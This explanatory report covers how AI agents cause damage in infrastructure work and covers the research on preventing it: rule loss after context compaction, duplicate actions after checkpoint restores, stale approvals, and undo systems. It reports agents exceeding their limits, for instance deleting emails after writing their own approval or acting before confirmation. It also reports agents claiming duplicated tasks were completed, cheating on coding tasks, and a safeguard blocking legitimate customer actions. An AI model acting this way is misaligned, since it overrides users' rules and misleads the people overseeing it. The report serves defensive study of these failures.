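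*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested seven models on nine rules by giving an agent a rule and later asking it to do what the rule forbade. No model broke a rule that was still in the conversation. After compaction, the models broke the rule in 30 per cent of runs. When they were never given a rule, they carried out the request in 47 per cent of runs, so they would readily do many of the things the rules forbade.

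The effect was smaller for the rule most relevant here, a ban on deleting production data. Compaction raised violations of that rule by 14 percentage points, or three of 21 runs, compared with 62 points for a ban on sending email outside the company. Models often refuse obviously destructive requests even without a rule, but they have no such reason to refuse an ordinary action that one company forbids. Deleting something called `billing-test` may look just as ordinary to a model. Chen also used unusually short summaries, which lose more rules, so violation rates may be lower in practice.

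Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on long programming tasks with three rules against cheating. On average, the first summary was missing about one of the three rules, and the tenth was missing about two. Later summaries are based on earlier ones, so a lost rule rarely comes back. Claude Opus 4.6's summaries were missing an average of 0.5 rules and GPT-5.3-Codex's were missing 2.7, even though the instructions explicitly asked for the user's constraints. Newer models may do better.

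They also examined 44 real coding sessions. The summaries lost 6.2 per cent of the users' feature requirements, but 36.8 per cent of their instructions about what not to do or touch. An agent can often recover a feature requirement from the files it has already written, but an instruction such as "this is production, don't touch it", which Grigorev gave his agent, may exist only in the conversation.

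In the programming tasks, the agents that cheated started cheating before the first compaction, so these results don't show that lost rules caused the violations. The evidence linking lost rules to violations comes from the inbox simulation and Chen's tests.

### Keeping rules outside the conversation

The simplest remedy is to keep the rules in a separate list and add that list to the conversation after every compaction. Wang and colleagues had a small language model read each user message and save any lasting rules. This method preserved 90 to 95 per cent of the rules in their three main test settings, compared with an average of 17 per cent for the compaction methods they tested. Agents also chose the permitted action in 93 to 96 per cent of multiple-choice tests, up from about 54 per cent.

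Chen also found that compaction caused no extra violations when the rule was in the system message, a set of standing instructions that the harness doesn't summarise. When the same rule was in an ordinary user message, compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points.

Agents can break a rule even when it has been preserved. In Wang and colleagues' simulation, agents deleted emails in 13 sessions after the scripted user had repeated the rule. One agent wrote its own approval and then acted on it. Another asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time. Nothing prevented this because the tool worked without approval. Chen found no violations when software reinserted the rule, but those runs ended after a single decision, whereas the email agents kept working and had many more chances to break theirs.

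A saved note that finance uses `billing-test` could make a harmful deletion less likely at the shop. An enforced limit, such as a credential that can't delete the database, still works if the summary omits the note. Yue had asked only for suggestions, so her agent could have worked with permission to read email but not delete it.

### Do past incident reports make an agent better?

An agent can also search a collection of reports on earlier incidents for cases like the current one. Odmark, Rubin and van der Vyver (2026), in *A measurement substrate for agentic Kubernetes operations*, tested whether this helps. They hypothesized that an agent would improve steadily as its collection grew, across different kinds of faults, and by enough to justify maintaining the collection.

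Researchers introduced faults into a Kubernetes cluster and had an agent called Emily repair them. In half the runs, Emily received the most similar past reports, including reports of failed repairs. In the control runs, the software replaced the similarity measure with random values and discarded every match as too distant, so Emily saw no past reports. The cluster, the faults and the agent were otherwise the same.

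The main experiment had 120 runs, 20 for each of three faults under each condition. On the score, shown here out of 100, a run could earn 20 points for detecting the fault, 30 for diagnosing it, 30 for fixing it and 20 for not causing new problems.

| Fault | Without reports | With reports | Difference | Statistically significant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing key in a stored secret | 80.5 | 86.3 | +5.8 | Yes |
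| Processor limit set too low | 59.2 | 68.2 | +9.1 | No |
| Misconfigured readiness check | 88.9 | 85.8 | −3.2 | No |
| All three | 76.2 | 80.1 | +3.9 | No |

The differences are calculated from unrounded scores. Before the experiment, Odmark and colleagues decided to treat the hypothesis as confirmed if at least two of the three faults showed a significant gain. Only one did, so they limited their plans and postponed further investment in the collection.

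The overall gain was 3.9 points, with an uncertainty range from a loss of about two points to a gain of about ten, so past reports may still be useful. But the prediction that they would bring a broad improvement, and that it would grow as more reports were collected, failed.

In further runs, reports raised the score for the missing-key fault by 8 to 11 points regardless of the size of the collection, even when Emily could draw on only the five closest reports. For the processor-limit fault, the apparent gain disappeared in a repeat with 40 runs per condition, and Emily scored 3.1 points lower with the reports than without them. Odmark and colleagues attribute this to misleading matches. Most of the reports that resembled the processor fault were about memory limits, because both kinds of report use the same vocabulary, and Emily tended to copy their fix, which was to raise the memory limit.

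The experiment also corrected an earlier estimate. Odmark and colleagues had compared real incidents for which Emily found relevant reports with incidents for which it found none, and the reports seemed to improve performance by 19 per cent. But a relevant report exists only if something similar has happened before, so they were comparing familiar problems with new ones. The control runs removed that bias by using the same faults with and without reports.

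An older paper, *Agent Workflow Memory* (2024), reported gains from a related method, which extracts reusable routines from completed web tasks and gives them to the agent for later ones. The two results are compatible because searching a shop's website takes much the same steps each time, while two Kubernetes faults can have similar symptoms but need different repairs.

Neither kind of gain shows that memory prevents damage. Odmark and colleagues published only the combined score, so the improvement on missing keys could come entirely from better diagnosis. None of the faults they tested involved lost data. A more relevant test would include faults whose most obvious repair deletes something, like the credential mismatch at PocketOS. It would count how often the agent made that repair with and without access to a report of the earlier accident.

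## Resuming from a checkpoint: actions that run twice

A checkpoint lets an agent wait hours or days for a person's approval and then carry on. When the agent resumes, though, the software may repeat an action it has already taken, or apply the approval to a cluster that has changed since the person saw the prompt. In a small experiment from March 2026, agents restored to an earlier checkpoint repeated a completed action in all ten runs.

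### How LangGraph pauses for a person

A LangGraph workflow is made of nodes, which are functions that share a saved record called the state. According to LangChain's *Interrupts*, a pause for approval works like this:

1. The code in a node calls the function `interrupt()` with a question for the person.
2. LangGraph stops the node and saves the state under a thread ID, which identifies this piece of work.
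3. The application shows the question, and LangGraph waits indefinitely.
4. The person answers, and the application resumes the work with the same thread ID.
5. LangGraph starts the node again from its first line. This time `interrupt()` returns the person's answer, and the rest of the node runs.

Because of the fifth step, any code that comes before the question in the same node runs twice. Nodes that finished earlier don't run again, because LangGraph has saved their results. If a node calls a smaller workflow that contains the pause, the code before that call also runs twice.

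Restarting can also attach an answer to the wrong question. When a node asks several questions, LangGraph matches the saved answers to them by position. Suppose a node lists the fictional shop's idle databases alphabetically and asks about each one before deleting it. The developer says yes to the first, `catalog-test`. If `billing-test` has become idle by the time the node restarts, it will be first on the list, and LangGraph will apply the "yes" to deleting that database and the invoices in it. LangChain warns developers not to ask questions in a loop over a list that may change.

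### A server created twice

Suppose the shop's agent adds a server before a sale. In this pseudocode, `ask_person` stands for LangGraph's `interrupt()`:

```
node add_server:
    server = create_server("large")
    answer = ask_person("Send customers to the new server?")
    if answer == "yes":
        send_customers_to(server)
```

The first run creates server A and pauses. When the developer answers "yes", the node starts again, creates server B and sends customers there. Server A keeps running and costing money, and the workflow has no record of it because the first run never finished. The node also restarts to receive a "no", so it still creates server B.

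The corrected version asks first and creates the server in a separate node:

```
node ask:
    answer = ask_person("Create a large server and send customers to it?")
    save answer

node add_server:
    if answer == "yes":
        server = create_server("large")
        send_customers_to(server)
```

Restarting `ask` now repeats only the question. In *Pre-interrupt() code re-runs on resume*, a thread on LangChain's forum, a developer complains that splitting nodes this way feels like "ceremony" and asks for a supported way for a node to detect that it is resuming.

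The corrected version can still create two servers if the program crashes after the cloud creates the server but before LangGraph saves the node's result, because LangGraph runs the unfinished node again after the restart. LangChain's *Durable execution* describes three saving modes. The strictest, `sync`, writes every checkpoint before the next step starts, but the program can still stop between creating the server and saving the result. The loosest, `exit`, saves only when the workflow ends or pauses, so a crash can leave many completed actions unrecorded.

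Other agent libraries have the same gap. LlamaIndex's *Durable workflows* describes resumption as "at-least-once" and tells developers to make each step safe to repeat.

### Request identifiers

Ordinary programs face a similar problem when a network reply goes missing, because the request may have either succeeded or failed. The usual remedy is to attach an identifier to each request so that the service can detect repeats. Amazon's cloud service, AWS, calls this identifier a client token, and its guide *Ensuring idempotency in Amazon EC2 API requests* explains how it works when creating servers. This table assumes that the first request succeeded and named an availability zone, a separate part of a cloud region.

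| The second request has | Result |
|---|---|
| The same token and the same settings | No second server |
| The same token but a different machine type | An error |
| The same token but a different availability zone | A second server |
| A new token | A second server |

According to AWS's *clientToken*, AWS generates a random token if the caller doesn't supply one. Code that runs again without its own token therefore creates a second server.

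Identifiers can also expire. The payments company Stripe may delete an identifier once it is 24 hours old, and then treats a request that reuses it as new. If a workflow charges a card, waits over a weekend for approval and then repeats the charge, the customer may pay twice.

The larger problem with agents is that this protection works only if the caller resends the same request. Ordinary retry code does that. But if someone restores an agent to a checkpoint from before it wrote the request, the model has no record of that request and writes a new one, which may have a different identifier, machine type or zone.

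### ACRFence: duplicates after restoring a checkpoint

*ACRFence* (Zheng, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that pays Bob $500 under a random reference number. When the agent crashes, its framework restores a checkpoint from before the payment. The model then generates the payment request again with a new reference number, so the bank doesn't recognize it as a duplicate, and Bob receives $1,000 in total.

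They tested this with Claude Code running the open-weight model Qwen3-32B, connected to simulated services such as a bank and a cloud provider. All ten runs that restored a checkpoint produced a duplicate, while none of the ten runs without a restore did.

The comparison is good evidence that restoring caused the duplicates. It is less useful for estimating how often this happens, because ten out of ten is compatible with a true rate as low as about 69 per cent, and the test covered only one model and no real services. The paper therefore goes too far in concluding that agents "inevitably" write different requests after a restore. But if a restore removes the record of a payment and leaves the instruction to make it, the agent will probably pay again.

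Zheng and colleagues also collected at least 45 reports of side-effect problems from users and developers of 12 agent frameworks. In CrewAI, agents sent emails again, and in n8n, retries repeated charges. Users of Claude Code reported that a tool ran twice after they approved it. None of the 12 frameworks guarantees that a tool call takes effect exactly once. Not all the reports concern checkpoints. In Cursor, for example, undoing one agent's work also reverted the work of others.

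The proposed remedy, ACRFence, is a program that sits between the agent and its tools and records every irreversible action in an effect log. After a restore, a second language model compares each new call with the log. If the agent repeats the payment to Bob under a new reference, ACRFence returns the old receipt without paying again. If the recipient has changed, ACRFence blocks the call until someone explicitly starts a new branch of the work. Zheng and colleagues have not implemented this, so nobody knows how often the second model would mistake a new action for a repeat.

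A used approval has to be recorded as spent in a place that restoring the agent can't reset.

### When the agent remembers its first attempt

An agent that keeps its memory can still create duplicates if it doesn't know whether a request worked. *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?* (Li, 2026) tested nine models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including billing and software deployment. Most runs included instructions to perform every action exactly once. The table shows how often the six strongest models duplicated an action.

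| What happened to the first request | Runs with a duplicate |
|---|---|
| It took effect, but the reply was lost | 0.5% |
| It took effect 90 seconds after the agent sent it | 56% |
| The network delivered it twice | 74% |

When only the reply was lost, the agents looked up the result, found it and stopped. When the request was still on its way, they found nothing and tried again. Both requests then went through.

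Li proves that checking can't solve this in general. Suppose that, whenever a request is lost, the agent notices and finishes the task within a time T. Let λ be the time a change takes to show up when the agent looks, and δ the delay before the original request takes effect. If

δ > T + λ

then up to the moment it tries again, the agent sees exactly what it would have seen if the request had been lost. It therefore makes the same second attempt and creates a duplicate. Waiting longer helps only if the agent knows the maximum delay. With a fixed delay of 90 seconds, a two-minute wait led to exactly one action in 99 per cent of runs. With delays between 40 seconds and two hours, even waiting an hour left duplicates in 16 per cent.

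Identifiers worked better. When every service accepted them, agents used them in 98 per cent of runs, and the overall duplicate rate fell from 28 to 4 per cent. When agents retried delayed requests, the 432 retries that reused the original identifier caused no duplicates, while the two that used a new identifier each caused one.

These agents could reuse an identifier because it was still in their conversation. An agent restored to an earlier checkpoint would have lost it, so the harness has to store the identifier. Li suggests that the harness assign one identifier to each intended action and replace any identifier the model writes. People also can't rely on the agent to report a duplicate action. In 90 per cent of the runs that produced one, the agent reported the task as completed.

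### The cluster changes before the approval arrives

Repeating a deletion is often harmless because the target is already gone. It becomes dangerous if something new has taken the target's name. Kubernetes' *Object Names and IDs* explains that people can reuse the name of a deleted object, but that every object gets its own UID, an identifier that no other object in the cluster ever has. Suppose the shop's agent asks for permission to delete an empty database:

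| Time | Event | UID of `search-test` |
|---|---|---|
| 9:00 | The agent asks to delete `search-test` | a1 |
| 11:00 | A colleague deletes the database by hand | None |
| 13:00 | The colleague creates a new `search-test` for a customer trial | b7 |
| 15:00 | The developer approves, and the agent resumes | b7 |

If the command gives only the name, it now deletes the customer's data. The developer approved this exact command, so a hash check like Podala Narasimha's would pass.

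Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use problem, and *Mind the Gap* (2025) applies the term to agents whose environment changes between two steps. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examines 17 published security flaws in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code, all since fixed. In 12, the approval never covered what the agent ran, and in the other five, it stayed valid after a relevant change. In one OpenClaw case, a user's approval to run a script stayed valid after the script's contents had changed.

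Santos-Grueiro also tested whether agents notice such changes. Their instructions allowed an action only while its approval and the conditions behind it still held, and in 36 runs per model something changed partway through. When they got no warning, GPT-5.6 Sol completed the task without valid authority in 25 runs and Claude Sonnet 5.5 in 30, though some of the changes were impossible for the agents to detect. When the software told them about the change, the numbers fell to one and zero. A tool for checking the status reduced GPT-5.6 Sol's failures to two, because it used the tool in 34 runs, but Sonnet still failed in 22. It is safer for software to check automatically than to rely on the model to check.

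### Checking again before the deletion

LangChain advises developers to reread external data after a long pause, but its ready-made approval component doesn't do this when it runs an approved call, according to Santos-Grueiro. The developer therefore has to add the check. The data could still change between that check and the deletion, so the final check should be part of the deletion request itself.

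Kubernetes supports this through preconditions. Kubernetes' *DeleteOptions* lists two, the object's UID and its resource version, a value that changes whenever the stored object does. The agent's software could attach these to the request:

```
"preconditions": {
    "uid": "a1",
    "resourceVersion": "812"
}
```

At 15:00 the UID is b7, so Kubernetes refuses the deletion and returns a "409 Conflict" error. The resource version covers the case where the object is the same but somebody has changed its settings.

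The software has to save both values when it prepares the prompt. If it reads them just before the deletion, it gets b7 and the check passes. LangGraph makes this mistake easy, because a node that reads the UID and then asks the question will read the UID again when it resumes. The reading therefore belongs in an earlier node:

```
node inspect:
    save uid, version, time of last entry and current time

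node ask:
    answer = ask_person("Delete search-test?", saved facts)

node delete:
    if answer != "yes": stop
    if saved facts are over 10 minutes old: inspect and ask again
    if there are new entries: inspect and ask again
    delete search-test only if uid and version still match
```

The separate check for new entries is necessary because the resource version tracks the Kubernetes object and not the rows in the database, so it stays the same when finance adds an invoice. Similarly, a namespace's version doesn't show whether someone has added a database inside it. The version can also change for harmless reasons, such as a status update, and then the developer has to approve again needlessly.

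The time limit runs from when the software read the facts, because the developer's answer at 15:00 relies on information that is six hours old. KubeIntellect's second version has no such limit. The right limit depends on how fast the facts change, and *Approved Too Late* (2026) notes that related work on checking agents' actions doesn't estimate how long an approval stays valid. For example, suppose something important about a database changes at random about once a month. An approval based on ten-minute-old facts would then be out of date about once in 4,300 cases, and one based on three-day-old facts about once in ten.

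Preconditions don't detect a withdrawn approval, because withdrawing it doesn't change the database. To address this, Santos-Grueiro proposes a permit that covers one exact action, expires, and can be used only once. The service uses up the permit in the same operation that makes the change. If approvals are held in a different system from the resource, a withdrawn approval can still work until its permit expires, so a short expiry matters here too.

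### Identifiers, effect logs and durable execution

Durable-execution systems can also prevent duplicates by recording the result of each completed step and reusing it when the program restarts. LangGraph does this for nodes and for smaller units called tasks. According to Temporal's *LangGraph integration*, LangGraph can also run on Temporal, a separate durable-execution system, which then saves the results.

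| Method | What it guarantees | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Stored request identifier | The service carries out the request at most once | The service accepts identifiers and still remembers this one, and the retry has the same identifier and settings |
| Effect log, as proposed in ACRFence | A repeated action returns the old result and doesn't run again | Every irreversible action passes through the log, and the second model recognises repeats correctly |
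| Durable execution | A step with a saved result doesn't run again | The code follows the same path after a restart, and unfinished steps are safe to repeat |

Durable execution solves part of the problem Zheng and colleagues describe. If the system records the model's reply as a completed step, a restarted workflow reuses that reply, including its identifier and settings. But if a user deliberately goes back to a point before the reply, the model writes a new one. An effect log would suit that case better because it covers actions from the abandoned run.

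Restate's *Why checkpointing is not production grade durable execution* argues that agent frameworks' checkpoints leave 80 per cent of the hard work to the developer. Restate sells an alternative, and the figure isn't a measurement. But checkpoints do leave some work to developers. LangChain tells them to separate actions with side effects into tasks, keep the rest of the code predictable and use request identifiers.

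For the shop's new server, the `ask` node could generate the AWS token after the developer answers. In `sync` mode, LangGraph saves the token before `add_server` starts. If the program crashes after AWS has created the server, the retry sends the same token and AWS doesn't create another one. The workflow should save the machine type and availability zone along with the token, because if the model picked a different zone on the second attempt, AWS would create a second server despite the token.

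## STRATUS and later systems: undoing an agent's changes

Request identifiers and effect logs stop an agent from repeating an action, but they don't reverse an action that was wrong the first time. Several research systems now try to address this problem. STRATUS reverses the steps of a failed repair on Kubernetes, while Cordon keeps an agent's changes out of the real system until they pass a check. Tests of these systems mostly involve settings and files, which are fairly easy to restore. None of the systems can recover deleted data if no copy exists.

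### How STRATUS reverses a failed repair

Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025) argue that failures in large clouds are too frequent for people to handle each one. Their paper, *STRATUS*, describes a group of AI agents that repair cloud services without waiting for a person. One agent detects a failure, another diagnoses it and a third tries to fix it. A fourth, the undo agent, reverses the fix if it makes things worse.

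The repair agent works in transactions, which are short series of actions that STRATUS either keeps or reverses as a whole. The undo agent records the actions on a stack so that it can reverse the latest one first. STRATUS also computes a severity score, a number for how badly the system is doing, before and after each transaction. If the score hasn't risen, STRATUS keeps the changes. Otherwise the undo agent reverses them.

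Suppose the fictional shop's checkout service fails because a new release lacks a setting it needs to send requests, and the diagnosis agent wrongly blames a memory shortage. The severity scores in this example are invented.

| Step | Memory limit | Actions on the stack | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| The failure begins | 512 MB | None | 4 |
| The agent doubles the memory limit | 1,024 MB | 512 → 1,024 | 4 |
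| The agent doubles it again, and some pods no longer fit on their machines | 2,048 MB | 512 → 1,024, then 1,024 → 2,048 | 7 |
| The undo agent reverses the latest action | 1,024 MB | 512 → 1,024 | 4 |
| The undo agent reverses the earlier action | 512 MB | None | 4 |
| The agent tries again and adds the missing setting | 512 MB | Add setting | 0 |

The undo agent has to reverse the later action first, because the opposite order would have set the limit to 512 MB and then back to 1,024 MB. Undoing the changes also helps the second attempt. If the agent had added the missing setting while the limit was still 2,048 MB, some pods would still not have fitted on their machines, and the agent might have rejected the correct repair.

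### The no-regression property and its assumptions

Let V(s) be the severity of a state s. A transaction starts in state s₀, and its actions lead to state s₁. STRATUS then chooses the final state by this rule:

final state = s₁ if V(s₁) ≤ V(s₀), otherwise undo(s₁)

If undoing returns the system to s₀, then in both cases

V(final state) ≤ V(s₀)

Chen and colleagues call this property Transactional No-Regression, meaning that a finished transaction never leaves the system in a worse state than before it began. Each transaction starts where the previous one ended, so a series of failed repairs can't leave the system worse off either. The agent can therefore try a repair that may not work, which *STRATUS* describes as "safe exploration and iteration".

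The argument works only if undoing an action restores the earlier state. That is realistic for a change to a memory limit, but not for deleting a database, because creating a new one doesn't bring back the data.

It also assumes that nothing else changes the system during the transaction. If a colleague adjusts the same memory limit, the undo agent may overwrite the colleague's value. If an unrelated fault raises the severity score just after a good repair, STRATUS may reverse the repair.

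The most important assumption for preventing data loss is that the severity score reflects the damage. Suppose the shop's disk is full and an agent deletes `billing-test` to make room. The alert clears, the score falls and STRATUS keeps the deletion, because the score is based on alerts and service health and doesn't measure the loss of finance's invoices.

Finally, the property covers only the state at the end of a transaction. In the example, the second memory increase made the failure worse until the undo agent reversed it. Limiting the number of actions in a transaction reduces how much can go wrong before the next check, although a single action can still delete a database.

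### STRATUS in tests

The review *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026) reports that STRATUS repaired at least 1.5 times the share of problems that earlier agents did on AIOpsLab and ITBench, two collections of simulated cloud failures. The comparison is between complete systems, so it doesn't show how much undo contributed.

The ITBench result is also less impressive than it looks. Clark, Su and colleagues (2026) point out in *SREGym* that a simple loop that keeps restarting pods can "solve" 8 of ITBench's 18 repair problems by clearing the alert without fixing the fault.

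SREGym is a newer benchmark with 90 problems, and several of its developers also worked on STRATUS. It checks the state of the live system instead of relying on alerts. Each agent attempted every problem three times on an otherwise quiet cluster and three more times while the benchmark caused short, unrelated disturbances, such as network delays. The table shows how often the agents repaired the failure.

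| Agent and model | Quiet cluster | With disturbances |
|---|---|---|
| STRATUS, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 78.5% | 61.1% |
| Claude Code, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 75.6% | 76.3% |
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 63.7% | 61.9% |
| STRATUS, Kimi K2.5 | 40.4% | 41.9% |

Clark and colleagues attribute STRATUS's top score on the quiet cluster to its undo-and-retry mechanism. The evidence is weak because, with the same model, STRATUS repaired the failure in only eight more of 270 runs than Claude Code, and the two agents differ in other ways. For example, STRATUS has its own tools for processing monitoring data.

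Other figures show that STRATUS does benefit from retrying. On the quiet cluster, STRATUS with Sonnet 4.6 averaged 3.8 repair attempts when its diagnosis was wrong and 1.9 when it was right. It still repaired 61.5 per cent of the failures it had misdiagnosed. But Claude Code repaired 54.1 per cent of its own misdiagnosed failures without STRATUS's undo agent, so retrying alone may account for much of STRATUS's success on these failures.

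With disturbances, STRATUS fell 15 points behind Claude Code. Clark and colleagues found that all the agents tended to pursue the first plausible anomaly, even if it had nothing to do with the failure. A disturbance might also distort STRATUS's severity score and make it undo a good repair. That would be a serious problem in production, where unrelated disturbances are normal. The models tested have since been superseded, and newer ones may diagnose failures better, but a better model wouldn't by itself correct a misleading score.

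### Snapshots, reverse actions and held-back changes

STRATUS undoes changes by reversing actions in order. Other systems restore a snapshot, which is a copy of an earlier state, or hold changes back until someone or something accepts them.

| Way to undo | What it needs in advance | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a snapshot | A copy of the earlier state | It can remove later changes that people want to keep |
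| Reverse actions in order | A record of the actions and a working reversal for each | It can't recreate information that an action destroyed |
| Hold changes back | Software that intercepts each change before it takes effect | It can't recall a change after releasing it |

In *EvoUndo*, Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026) tested the weakness of snapshots with agents that modify their own harness, for example by changing a setting or adding a tool. In each of 300 tasks, the agent made one change, a legitimate second change followed, and the software then tried to undo only the first. An attempt succeeded if it reversed the first change and kept the second.

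| Method | Second change was to a different part of the harness | Second change was to the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Restore a full snapshot | 0 of 300 | 0 of 300 |
| Restore only what the first change affected | 300 of 300 | 159 of 300 |
| EvoUndo's generated recovery programs | 243 of 300 | 131 of 300 |

The full snapshot failed every time because it dated from before both changes, so restoring it removed both. This follows from the design of the test. Restoring a full snapshot is still fine when nothing worth keeping has happened since it was taken. But if the shop restores last night's backup over its current database to recover one deleted table, it loses this morning's orders. It would do better to restore the backup as a separate database and copy the missing table across.

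Restoring only the affected part worked perfectly when the second change was elsewhere, but it worked in only about half the tasks when both changes affected the same part. For example, if both changes add an item to the same list, restoring the old list removes both items.

Sah and colleagues' method, EvoUndo, has a language model write a recovery program for each change. The right program depends on the state before the change. If an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds, the program has to restore 30, but if there was no time limit before, it has to delete the new one. EvoUndo therefore records the earlier state and tests each program from many starting states before it accepts the change.

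EvoUndo didn't succeed in any task where the simpler method of restoring only the affected part failed. Sah and colleagues intend EvoUndo for cases where the software can't restore the old state directly, but they haven't shown that it does better there.

In their main experiment, 197 of the 478 changes that made the agent more capable (41 per cent) failed the recovery test at first. With only basic recovery operations, the model repaired none of the 197 when it got general feedback on its mistakes, and 38 when the feedback showed exactly what it had failed to restore. When it also had operations such as restoring an item to its old position in a list, it repaired 180 with only general feedback. A better model can't compensate for a missing recovery operation, so a company that wants an agent to be able to undo its work has to give it the tools to do so, such as a command that restores a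 deleted volume.

### Cordon: keeping changes out of the real system

An agent's changes are safest to undo before they take effect. Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) built *Cordon*, software that lets an agent work on a task without immediately affecting anything outside it. When the agent edits or deletes a file, Cordon makes the change in a separate copy that only the agent sees, and everyone else still sees the original. When the agent tries to send a message or call an outside service, Cordon holds the action in an outbox.

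At the end of the task, Cordon checks all the changes and pending actions together. It then applies them, discards them or asks a person. Checking them together can reveal problems that aren't visible in any single step. For example, an agent might read a log that contains a password, summarise the log and prepare a message to colleagues that includes the password.

Cordon's developers tested it on 45 tasks in which an agent took a risky action, such as leaking a secret or deleting many files. Without protection, the action went through in all 45. Simplified versions of existing safeguards stopped 14, missed 26 and detected five only afterwards. Cordon stopped all 45 actions before they took effect.

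The score was perfect partly because the developers chose tasks covering five types of risk that Cordon's rules address. In the deletion tasks, Cordon intervened when the number of deleted files exceeded a limit. Such a limit would catch an agent that erases a whole folder, but probably not one that deletes a single database called `billing-test`.

An action that Cordon stops for approval still goes ahead if the person approves it. In one version of the experiment, the test program approved all 45 requests that Cordon raised. In the formula for expected loss, Cordon can raise c, the share of harmful actions that reach a person, but d still depends on whether the person refuses them. Cordon's advantage over an ordinary prompt is that it can show the actual result of a command, such as a list of deleted files, before the deletion is final.

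Cordon didn't noticeably hinder ordinary work. On a customer-service benchmark, the agent completed 90.0 per cent of tasks with Cordon and 87.5 per cent without it, and it completed every task in a command-line set either way. When the program approved every request, the average time for the 45 risky tasks rose from 25.6 to 31.4 seconds.

### What a 4-millisecond rollback measures

Cordon's developers also measured how quickly it could undo a failed step, compared with git commands. They used five scripted failures, with no language model involved, and ran 15 trials for each method.

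| Method | Median rollback time | Files still wrong afterwards (median) | Trials in which work could continue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cordon | 4.17 ms | 0 | 15 of 15 |
| Git restore | 10.99 ms | 73 | 0 of 15 |
| Git reset and clean | 21.74 ms | 0 | 12 of 15 |

`git restore` left so many files wrong because it doesn't remove new files that git isn't tracking. `git reset` and `git clean` removed them but didn't restore changed file permissions.

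The reliability matters more than the speed. Cordon can roll back in 4.17 milliseconds because it copies the files before the agent changes them, so it only has to discard the altered copy. Including the failed step and the check that work can continue, Cordon took 179 milliseconds, longer than the git commands (100 to 111 milliseconds).

The test covered only local files, so it doesn't show how long it takes to recover a deleted cloud database. AWS needed about a day to recover one after the DataTalks.Club accident.

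Holding changes back is also harder with infrastructure than with files. An agent can keep working with an edited copy of a file, but if Cordon holds back a request to create a server, the agent has no server to test. Some services can delay the dangerous part themselves. Railway, for example, waits 48 hours before erasing a deleted volume, and this works even if the agent doesn't run inside software like Cordon.

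### UndoBench: agents that can do a task but can't repair it

An agent may also have to recover when a change fails halfway. Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured this separately from the ability to do the task. They ran each task twice with the same settings, once normally and once with a fault. The recovery rate counts only the pairs in which the normal run succeeded:

recovery rate = pairs in which both runs succeeded / pairs in which the normal run succeeded

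In the main experiment, the service carried out the agent's request, but the agent never received the reply. Two small Llama models completed 83.5 per cent of normal runs and had a recovery rate of 46.7 per cent. Many failures were duplicate actions, which can also happen after someone restores an agent to a checkpoint.

The gap remained in newer models. Gemini 3.8 Flash completed about 81 per cent of the normal runs, but its recovery rate was 21 per cent when it simply retried after a lost reply. The recovery rate is imprecise (plausible range 3 to 44 per cent) because the test repeated only 12 different tasks.

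The timing of the fault made a large difference to the recovery rate. The next table shows the combined recovery rates of Gemini 3.8 Flash and GLM-5.2 on four multi-step tasks.

| Method | Fault before the change | Fault during the change | Fault after the change, before the reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retry | 77.2% | 0% | 43.1% |
| Retry with request identifiers | 77.4% | 0% | 46.0% |
| Check the current state, then retry | 76.9% | 25.9% | 75.0% |

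If a fault occurs before the change, retrying is safe because nothing has happened. If it occurs after the change, checking first shows that the work is already done. A fault during the change is the hardest case because the system is in neither the old state nor the intended one, and simple retries never recovered from it.

Checking first helped with only one of the four tasks, a switch from an old version of a cloud service to a new one. The agent found that the new version was already running and only had to redirect the traffic. In a Git task, the interrupted command left a lock file that blocked every further attempt. In a storage task, the check couldn't detect a partly finished upload. In a database task, the interrupted change had created some tables, but the database's records didn't match them. So an agent needs to be able to detect half-finished work and safely complete or remove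 it.

UndoBench doesn't test the main ways of undoing a change. Sah and colleagues left out restoring a checkpoint, partly because they couldn't take a snapshot of a remote cloud or payment service. They also left out reverse actions, because the agents had none available. The version of EvoUndo they tested had no reverse actions or access to the remote state, so it mostly retried and did about as well as simple retries. The low recovery rates are therefore for agents that had no undo system. STRATUS's stack might have helped in the interrupted tasks, but only if it could reverse a half-finished step.

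### POLAR: looking for a way back before acting

All these systems act after a change or delay it. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, instead look for a way to reverse an action before the agent takes it. A person who knows the domain first writes down which tools can reverse which others, and how completely. When the agent proposes an action, POLAR searches these entries for a series of steps that would undo it. It then scores each step from 0 to 1:

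- An exact reversal scores close to 1.
- A reversal with some loss, such as a cancellation fee, scores less.
- An action that nobody can reverse, such as sending an email, scores 0.

The score of the whole series is that of its weakest step:

score = min(score of step 1, score of step 2, …)

Suppose the agent plans to reduce the number of copies of a service and then delete a database. Reducing the copies scores 1 and the deletion scores 0, so the plan scores 0. In the tests, POLAR blocked anything that scored below 0.8.

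This could improve approval prompts. Alongside the command, the developer would see that the only way to recover `billing-test` is a backup from last week, or that there is no way to recover it. However, the recovery path is only a hypothesis, because POLAR doesn't run the reverse steps to check that they work. At DataTalks.Club, a recovery path based on the 2 a.m. snapshot would have looked fine until the deletion removed Grigorev's access to the snapshot.

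The experiments don't test this use. Kang and colleagues ran six models on simulated customer-service tasks for an airline, a shop and a telecoms company, and POLAR blocked actions automatically. The agents' average score rose in 8 of the 18 combinations of model and company. Qwen3-8B's score rose from 0.35 to 0.46 on the airline tasks, while the stronger Qwen3.5-27B's fell from 0.38 to 0.17 on the shop tasks. POLAR often blocked returns and exchanges there, although these irreversible actions may be what a customer wants.

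The recovery path itself may have contributed little. When the researchers removed nearly all the entries for the airline, POLAR blocked almost every change, and Qwen3-8B's score rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 with the full set of entries. The benefit could come from blocking changes in general. The scores also measure completed tasks, not how much harm POLAR prevented.

POLAR has another mode that asks the user "Do you confirm? (yes/no)", but only when it finds no recovery path. Kang and colleagues withhold the results for this mode because their records conflict. Nobody has yet shown that people make better decisions when they see a recovery path. A useful next test would give two groups the same harmful commands and show the recovery path to only one group.

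### What undo can't restore

Undo can't recover lost data unless a copy, such as a snapshot, survives the accident. At PocketOS, the ordinary backups became unavailable along with the volume. Before a deletion, an agent's software should therefore confirm that a separate, usable copy exists.

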